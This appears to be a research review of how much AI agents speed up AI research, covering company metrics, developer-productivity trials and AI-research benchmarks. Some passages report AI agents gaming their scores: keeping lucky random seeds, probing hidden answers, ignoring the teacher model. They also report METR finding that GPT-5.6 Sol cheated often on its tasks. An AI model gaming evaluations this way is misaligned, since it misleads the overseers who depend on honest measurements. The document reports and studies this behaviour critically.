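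Interviews for the same report help to explain the gap. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", output that looks like work but has to be checked, repaired or thrown away. They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This testimony is limited, but it is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than any of the usage figures because it concerns an agent contributing ideas to the next model. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

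### Tasks completed without help

OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures come from an updated method, so they don't continue the series in the September report.

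The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the second result by calling it a 75% failure rate, because the other 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in. A researcher who had to give one hint may still have saved most of an afternoon.

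OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, in which case the increase doesn't measure capability alone. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that agents succeed at 25% of serving-code tasks and 79% of monitoring tasks, and never get any better at either:

- In March researchers delegate 90 serving-code tasks and 10 monitoring tasks. Agents complete about 22 of the first and 8 of the second, for a success rate of 30%.
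- By October researchers have learned what agents are good at, and they delegate 50 of each. Agents complete about 12 and 40, for a success rate of 52%.

The rate has risen by 22 percentage points, almost exactly the increase OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks, even though the agents have not improved. Grouping tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Monitoring a training run can take three hours because the run is slow, while three hours of work on serving code may be difficult throughout.

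There is some reason to think such a shift took place. OpenAI's September report, which breaks down agent use by type of work from January to August, shows notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs, where the success rate was 79%. But it also shows researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would tend to lower the overall success rate, so the two effects could cancel out. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the success rates for each type of work in March and October and weighting both sets by the March mix of work. The change in mix seems unlikely to explain the whole doubling, since models did improve over those months, but the doubling does not cleanly measure how much they improved.

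In the September data, OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 30 and leave 30 in doubt, this method gives a success rate of 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Anthropic's rule is stricter in this respect, because it counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded. This difference is one reason why Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% don't show that Claude is the better researcher. The companies also use different judges and tasks, and Anthropic groups its tasks by kind instead of by length.

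OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents that complete about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided may well meet that definition, since it doesn't require independence or a particular success rate. But a human intern who failed or needed help with two out of three one-day assignments would take up a lot of other people's time.

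### Experiments per researcher

More experiments would be better evidence of faster research than more code, because researchers find out which ideas work by running experiments. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, even though the company had paused some training in July. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex. But the company's compute also grew significantly, as OpenAI points out, and more compute lets researchers run more experiments whether or not agents help them.

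Counting experiments per unit of compute would help separate the two explanations, but agents make it easy to launch many small experiments where a person might have thought longer and run one large one. The count would then rise, though researchers might learn more or less than before. An average over active experimenters also leaves out anyone who ran no experiments, so it can change because different people are running them.

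OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics, because an improvement reaches a model only after someone has designed it, written tests for it, built the infrastructure to try it at scale, caught the bugs and integrated it into the main training run. As agents take over the easy steps, people spend more of their time on the steps that agents can't do, and those steps come to determine how fast the work goes. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

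### Commercial interest and outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the agents whose usefulness they are measuring. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent workdays in *the work now within reach*, a post about how customers spend more as they find more value in its products. Anthropic's figures of 90% and 45 times appeared in a document for prospective investors, where securities law penalises misleading statements. The companies' commercial interest may help to explain why they publicise measures of heavy use, but it doesn't make the numbers false.

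Companies also have reasons to understate their progress, since reporting very fast progress invites regulation and may trigger commitments in their own safety policies. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

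METR's visit is the best outside check on any of these internal records so far, but the public can follow only part of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as the automation index.

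## Surveys and controlled studies of developer productivity

Company logs record what people produce with agents, but not what the same people would have produced without them. To estimate that, researchers have surveyed developers, run trials that randomly assign when developers may use AI, and followed firms and programmers as they adopted it. The surveys give the highest estimates of overall productivity but are also the most prone to error.

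### What developers report

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The company's records gave some support to the reported productivity gain, since merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering teams adopted Claude Code.

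The staff also estimated that without Claude they would never have done 27% of the work it helped them with, such as documentation, data dashboards and small repairs. If shares of work correspond to shares of output, these tasks made up about 16% of everything they produced. If output rose from 100 to 150, that is 24 of the 50 extra units, so about half of the gain came from tasks that people hadn't thought worth doing by hand. Some may have been quite useful, but on average they were probably worth less than the work people would have done anyway.

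Reported gains then grew quickly. In an Anthropic survey quoted in a comment on Redwood Research's post about the company's productivity, 16 staff estimated their gains from Claude Opus 4.6 at 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. Later, in March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

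Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about biases or the question's exact meaning, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In the Mythos Preview system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic also warned that gains on individual tasks don't translate one-for-one into research progress. When the company followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, the contributions proved smaller than first claimed. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be reliable execution of an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

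Redwood Research offers a stricter reading of "four times as productive," in which Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but getting four hours of work from each technical employee for every hour they work now. Respondents weren't asked to make that comparison. People can honestly report that they finish familiar projects four times as fast even if the company as a whole gains much less.

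METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including academics, software engineers and founders, between February and April 2026, and tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value. Respondents answered one question about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, and three about value, meaning how much more useful work they delivered. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has become ten times faster, but has gained nothing in value if the dashboard is worth only an hour of ordinary work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question.

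METR regards value as closer to what matters for AI research. It recommends that AI companies ask about value and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. But METR's own figures are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own employees reported the lowest gains of any group, and METR tentatively suggests this is because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before.

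METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined seven technical staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that they completed the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have unaided. It treats these estimates as a soft upper bound on their actual productivity gain, because people choose to use agents for the tasks that agents speed up most.

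### METR's two trials

The finding that made METR's staff cautious comes from a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. These were large, mature projects with high standards and an average of 1.1 million lines of code. The trial worked as follows:

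1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The developers did the work, recorded their screens, submitted the code for the project's usual review and reported how long everything had taken.

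Allowing developers to use AI increased completion time by 19% across 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce completion time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Because the developers defined the tasks before randomization, they couldn't inflate the result by splitting work up or writing more code. The trial's weakness is its narrow setting. AI was least useful to people who already knew a huge codebase well, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The result is also dated, since the models tested were far weaker than current agents, and Becker and colleagues warned that it might not hold for later models.

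The gap between perceived and measured speed may have outlasted the slowdown. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that their uplift in March 2025 had been about 1.3x. The developers in the trial believed something similar (taking 20% less time is a 1.25-fold speed-up), but they were in fact slower. As a rough illustration, they overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error in Anthropic's poll would reduce 4x to about 2.7x, which is still a large gain, but nobody knows whether the error is still that size.

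In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the real effect.

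The main problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part at all. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

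One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Leaving out such tasks can make a trial greatly understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and one that takes twenty hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of about 50%. If the developer submits only the nine two-hour tasks, the trial would measure a saving of 5%.

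METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in the same data. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are presumably most like the ones they withheld. But without AI, most people would have left the tenth task undone rather than spend twenty hours on it. The gain from AI would then be the value of the finished task, which may be much less than that of eighteen hours of work.

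METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that participants can't select, and assigning each developer to use AI for either all tasks or none. The last design would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer developers would agree to take part.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Because trials are so hard to run, the best recent evidence comes from following people who adopted AI in their ordinary jobs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered a doubling of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

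The average active developer at the company opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to other developers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% at first and by more as developers used the tools more, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike. Some of it could also be due to AI, for example through automated reviewers that served everyone, so the total effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Adoption wasn't random, and two other statistical methods gave much smaller average effects of 14% and 18%, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

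The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but code that works today could still be hard to maintain next year.

### From commits to downloads

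Pull requests are still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effect of AI through to finished software, using public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 an apparent non-user might have been using AI privately. The estimated effect of autocomplete and agents together shrinks at almost every stage:

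| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues calculated these totals by adding separate estimates for autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed all of these gains. They also averaged each person's percentage change, so people who had previously done little count as much as full-time programmers. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active, who are probably more like the engineers at an AI company.

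The 30% may understate the gain in finished software, because a release counts as one whether it contains two new features or twenty, and many projects release on a schedule. App store data measure use as well as output. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome extension stores, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps weren't very good or people had no way of finding them.

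### Where the gains are lost

The loss is best documented in code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a person dropped from 39% to 21%. AI-written changes that people did review took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge than comparable changes by the same author.

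*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects from 224 AI developers and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as operators of agent fleets, the review rate fell below 30%.

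Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there too, and describes this as an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. In response, it has Claude check every proposed change before it merges. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This is good evidence that automated review is worth adding to human review, but little evidence about whether it can replace human review, because the test left out all the bugs that people did catch. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which would use up the attention it is meant to save.

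After review, someone still has to test the product, polish it and find out whether anyone wants it, and writing code faster does little to shorten this work. Coordination also gets harder. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, so people have to spend time choosing among them.

Some of the additional code was never worth much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that in the 2025 trial, developers' completed changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long on tasks where they could use AI, even though those tasks were chosen at random. Kwa also lists things that METR staff have generated with AI and would never have written by hand, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. People may also write more code than is useful because working with agents is fun.

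### How far this applies to AI companies

Demirer and colleagues' data exclude internal software, which includes most research code. A script for an experiment only has to run, and doesn't need polish, a release or customers. One Anthropic employee said in the 2025 study that throwaway research code "goes straight to Claude". The steep losses between commits and downloads therefore probably overstate an AI company's losses at the same stages. But an experiment can still be wasted if nobody learns anything from it or if the improvement it suggests fails in a larger model.

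The company in He and colleagues' study is a closer match, since it encouraged experimentation and put no limit on spending. They regard it as an upper bound for the software industry, but an AI company could still exceed it. The software company's developers used an average of $856 of Claude Code each in April 2026, while OpenAI's median researcher used nearly three times that much in a single day in October. The heaviest quarter of users at the software company roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. If heavy use caused those gains, AI companies should do considerably better than 1.5x. But productive people may simply use more AI, in which case we can infer little from the comparison.

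The age of a project matters too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on mature projects. AI companies have plenty of new experimental code, on which agents should help a lot, but they also depend on large shared systems for training and serving models, where an error can be expensive.

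Epoch AI has made one of the few outside estimates of developer productivity on an AI company's own product. It asked three frontier models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's public Codex code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged changes that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours, by the models' estimates. This is consistent with AI greatly increasing the output of a few people on their best days. But the estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because those changes might not have been made at all without AI.

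The most important disagreement for the feedback loop is about why the gains grow. In He and colleagues' data, they grow as developers gain experience with the tools, and AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after any of three new model releases. Demirer and colleagues instead credit the models. Among people who took up Claude Code in its first weeks, the effect was stable for months and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whereas the effect of autocomplete stayed flat in a period when its model didn't change. An accelerating loop requires new gains with each model generation, which better models would provide, but gains from practice would eventually level off. Demirer and colleagues have the better evidence, since He and colleagues had only 36 developers without AI to compare against after the last release, and their method can't detect an improvement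 that reached everyone at once.

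## Tests of agents on AI research tasks

Company records aren't enough to fully separate the effect of better agents from the effect of researchers learning what to delegate. Tests avoid this problem by giving successive models, and sometimes human experts, the same task, budget and scoring rule. But a test needs a score, and much AI research has none that everyone accepts. Agents do best when someone else sets the goal and a program can check the result. There is less evidence about how they do on tasks that require more of their own judgement.

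### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

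Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speed-up does not measure how much faster real training would be, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For example, if engineers have spent years removing the same inefficiencies from a company's real training code, it might already run 40 times as fast as a naive version. A model that can make the naive version 52 times as fast would make the real code only 30% faster. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with the human is a little weaker, because Anthropic reports the human's working time but not Claude's.

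A similar test at OpenAI, called NanoGPT, produced much smaller gains. The agent gets one H100, a high-end AI chip, and has to change a training program so that a small language model reaches a target score sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, eliminated 9.7% of the original training time, which makes training about 1.1 times as fast. The best human solution eliminates 72.4%, which makes it 3.6 times as fast. The tests used different starting code and different human standards (a few hours of one person's work at Anthropic, the best known solution at OpenAI), so they don't show that Claude is the better researcher. Because results differ so much between tests, the speedup on one of them is a poor guide to how much faster an agent could make training in general.

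### OpenAI's self-improvement score

NanoGPT is one of a set of tests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. The launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), combines the tests into an "RSI Index". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the index, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

| Test | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Solve 41 real problems from OpenAI's experiments that took its researchers hours to days | 50.0% | 68.3% |
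| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a chosen benchmark within five hours | 38.8% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | Combined score | 41.7% | 57.9% |

The index isn't a plain average of these four scores, which would be about 30% and 47%. OpenAI's suite also includes a fifth test, based on machine-learning competitions, but the launch post omits its scores. The index can't be an equally weighted average of all five tests either, because GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, would have needed 105% on the fifth to reach its published index of 41.9%. OpenAI must therefore weight or rescale the scores, or include something else.

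As Huxiu points out, OpenAI has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, so the 57.9% score is neither a pass rate nor a measure of how close the company is to full RSI. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the 16-point rise comes from low-level code, where the score rose by 32 points. The individual results are more useful, particularly the debugging score, because those problems had delayed real research.

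In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says that success on NanoGPT doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate a frontier-scale training run. OpenAI also reports that the models often fell back on a narrow set of strategies in PostTrainBench Lite. They sometimes did worse when they reasoned for longer, because they optimised too narrowly for the evaluation.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. The model cheated so often in METR's software tasks that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) robust. METR based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the next major model, reports many results but no RSI Index score, so published RSI Index scores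 cover only two generations.

### An outside test of 27 models

Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, runs the *Vals RSI Index*, which shares a name with OpenAI's score but has its own tasks and a published scoring method. The October 2026 version tests 27 models on four open-ended problems, with 12 to 30 hours for each. A score of 0 is the starting point, 0.5 matches a chosen reference result, and 1 is the theoretical best.

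| Task | Starting point | Best agent | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.251 | 1.244 |
| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.370 | 0.823 | 0.850 |
| Improve the harness of an AI judge (agreement with human graders) | 50% | 81.5% | 93.6% |
| Train an open model to answer finance questions (accuracy) | 35.4% | 44.5% | 59.4% |

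The best agents beat the reference only in language-model training. That reference dates from 2019, and they beat it by combining techniques others had published. In the finance task, 20 of the 27 models failed to improve on the model they started with, and most of the 20 made it worse. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two candidates, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original model with a better prompt. That was sound judgement, but its score came from the better prompt rather than from successful training.

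Running more experiments did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials in the language-model task and finished behind most of the other models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and almost matched the reference. This is a reason for caution about OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher, since an experiment's value depends on who chose it and why. Vals AI concluded that the agents were best at running experiments and correcting misleading measurements, but lacked the judgement to find more promising directions and pursue them aggressively. Each model had only one run per task, so small differences in rank mean little.

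### An open-ended research project

Anthropic has also given agents an AI safety problem without telling them how to solve it, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They want to know how much of its ability the strong model will show if it learns only from the weak model's flawed answers.

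The metric, "performance gap recovered", measures how far a student gets from the weak teacher's performance (0) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (1). If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5.

The project went as follows:

1. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Their best score was 0.23.
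2. The team gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the models, data and basic tools, and pointed each copy in a different but vague direction.
3. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings and code. A server scored each method they submitted.
4. After five days and 800 cumulative hours, the best score was 0.97. The cost was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

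At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours in total, so the agents had roughly seven times as many hours. The agents could also invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The result shows that a team of agents can search for solutions to a well-defined problem cheaply and well, but not that an agent is four times as good as a researcher.

People chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the team picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The vague starting directions, a few words of human guidance, also accounted for much of the final result. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score (below 0.69).

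The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In a separate set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. The team had tried to make the data resistant to such tricks but did not predict any of the ones the agents found. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

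The best method carried over fairly well to new subjects, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human-tuned methods' scores. The second-best method worked on maths but made the coding results worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the improvement was only half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

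Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method failed. According to the shorter one, it was the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues say it was one of the top performers, with a score of 0.78. If they are right, the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested in production. Either way, the project produced an excellent score on small models but no measurable improvement in a commercial one. Companies face the same risk when experiments on large models cost too much and they look for improvements on small ones instead.

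### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's next-step test measures models' judgement partway through someone else's research. Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had set off on a detour. Various models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better.

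Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In Anthropic's check for judge bias, which used moments where the researcher's step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one step in ten, the two figures together imply that the model would have the better idea at roughly 24% of all steps. Researchers would have to go wrong at about two-thirds of steps before the model did better half the time. This is only an illustration, because neither set of moments is a random sample,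 but on these figures a researcher who always took the model's advice would usually do worse.

A model that is right 64% of the time when a researcher is about to waste an afternoon could still be very useful as a second opinion, but researchers don't know in advance when they are about to do so.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful test of experimental judgement so far. It measures how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from them once someone else has chosen the problem. To keep coding skill from affecting the result, the model under test only describes each experiment and interprets the outcome, while a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code.

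The eight tasks include selecting training data and training language models. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. The experts worked with the same coding agent and budget but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

The main measure is the expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changes the average. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

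This result matters more for takeoff than another increase in code would. Experiments need compute, so faster coding does little for a company whose researchers are waiting for chips. Getting the same result from half the compute eases the shortage of chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the ratio for the best models had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

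Model performance doubled only every 14.6 months when measured by the best solution at the end of the 40 hours, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress slows during each attempt at a task. Suppose an expert gets 95% of the way to a final score in 20 hours and spends the other 20 on the last 5%. A slightly better model might reach the expert's final score at hour 20. It would then count as twice as efficient, even if its final solution were only a few per cent better. The three-month doubling is therefore a poor guide to how fast final results are improving.

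The comparison is also between AI alone and humans who chose experiments without AI's help. Researchers at AI companies already have that help, so replacing them with Opus 5.5 would not necessarily make experiments 2.3 times as efficient. The tasks also don't resemble the largest experiments, which run on many chips at once and can take far longer to evaluate.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by whether they tuned a known recipe, combined published parts, modified a part or invented one. None of these contained an invention, but neither did any of the human submissions, only 8% of which modified a part, so this doesn't show that people are more original. Tuning and combining known methods is probably the best use of 40 hours on tasks like these. If so, the test can't show whether people or AI agents would be better at finding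 new methods.

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were better than Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to trust. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

### How much a clear score helps

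All of these tests gave the agents a score to aim at, or judged them by one afterwards. In real research, people often have to work out what to measure, and a poor choice can waste months. Jaffe and Sherburn examined this directly in four of their tasks by telling the models that they would be scored but hiding the scoring rule and the validation data.

Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts could see the scoring rule as they worked. Still, a loss of about half would be expected if part of the models' apparent skill came from having a reliable target. Opus 5.0 coped partly by building its own tests from public data it expected to resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly built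 its tests from pieces of its own training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly. This suggests that newer models are learning to build their own measures of progress, though both models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency.

### Is research taste the remaining human advantage?

Anthropic says people have an advantage in research taste "for now". TasteVal is strong evidence that people no longer have a secure lead in designing experiments for a problem someone else has posed. But it doesn't test the choice of problem, and its transcripts suggest that people are still better at judging which results to trust.

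There is less evidence on how well models choose what to work on. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which experienced researchers had picked the proposal they preferred from each pair. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Models agreed with them less often. But the benchmark measures agreement with experts rather than whether the chosen project turns out better, and the researchers agreed with each other more than chance would predict only after discussing their ratings. If experts disagree this much about which proposals are good, their judgment may be a less reliable advantage than they think.

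Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need taste, because they can try a diverse set of ideas and keep whatever works. This is convincing for their own project, where each training run took under two hours on small models, but much less so when one experiment occupies a large share of a company's chips, because trying everything would then use up scarce compute. Agents might use less compute on experiments by thinking longer before each one. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, but the efficiency estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

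Anthropic offers two interpretations of its evidence. In the bolder one, AI systems eventually acquire taste, as they do other capabilities they initially lack. The rise from 51% to 64% and the TasteVal trend both fit this interpretation, although neither covers the choice of problem. In the more conservative one, Claude never acquires good taste. Anthropic argues that progress would still compound in that case, because most advances are incremental and people could focus on setting directions while Claude did the rest.

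The conservative reading supports a large one-time gain in researchers' output better than a compounding one. Suppose setting directions takes 5% of researchers' time and Claude takes over the other 95%. Researchers could then direct up to twenty times as much work, though limited compute might keep them well below that. Further improvements in Claude's execution would save them no more time. For the gains to keep compounding, AI would also have to speed up the choice of directions, which is the part of research taste that these tests measure least.

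## Experiments in which an AI system improves itself

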